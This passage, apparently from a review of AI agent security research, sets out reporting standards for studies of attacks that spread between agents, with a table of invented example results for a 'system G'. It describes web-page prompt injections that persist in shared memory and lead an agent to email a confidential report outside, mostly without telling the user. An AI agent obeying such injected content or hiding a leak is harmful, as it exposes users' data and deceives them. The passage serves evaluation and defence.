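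According to the review, a study claiming that an attack spreads between agents should also measure each stage of the path, ending in a verified harm. The stages should follow from the attack, not from a single list applied to every kind of risk. The study should also include a suitable comparison. Of 21 evaluations of attacks that could also be tried on a single agent, only six made the single-agent comparison, so the other 15 couldn't establish whether interaction between agents had worsened the outcome.

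*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that security claims include task performance, the versions of the model and the program around it, the agent's permissions, its computing budget, and exactly which sources and components the system trusts (its trust boundary). Nguyen, Menon and colleagues add that a jailbreak study should include plain requests with the same number of tries as the jailbreaks. The table below combines these recommendations with what a stage model needs. Its last column gives invented entries for system G.

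| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Versions, permissions, computing budget, active safeguards and trust boundary | Two agents with shared memory; the second can send email; no filter |
| Attacks | Surfaces, number of distinct attacks and tasks, attacker's access and effort, date | 200 web-page attacks, each with its own task, written without access to G |
| Success | The event, the unit and the number of tries | Report sent to an outside address, per run, one try |
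| Stages | Entry rule and type of evidence for each | Persisted: canary appears in a memory write, according to the log |
| Counts | Runs that entered each stage and went on, by surface, with midway starts listed separately | 200 exposed, 50 persisted, 40 executed |
| Other endings | Refusals, blocks, early finishes, errors and censored runs, with reasons | 150 left out of the summary, 7 refused, 2 finished first, 1 reached the step limit |
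| Labelling errors | Sensitivity and specificity of any judge for each system and attack type, and false alarms in clean runs | No judge; 0 of 50 clean runs flagged |
| Uncertainty | Intervals for each transition that allow for repeated runs | Persisted to executed: 80% (67% to 89%) |
| Consequences | Severity, and whether the agent told the user | Confidential report leaked; 31 of 40 undisclosed |
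| Ordinary work | Tasks completed with and without attacks | 162 of 200 with, 44 of 50 without |
| Comparison | The same attacks and number of tries on every system, or standardised rates | Same 200 attacks on H |
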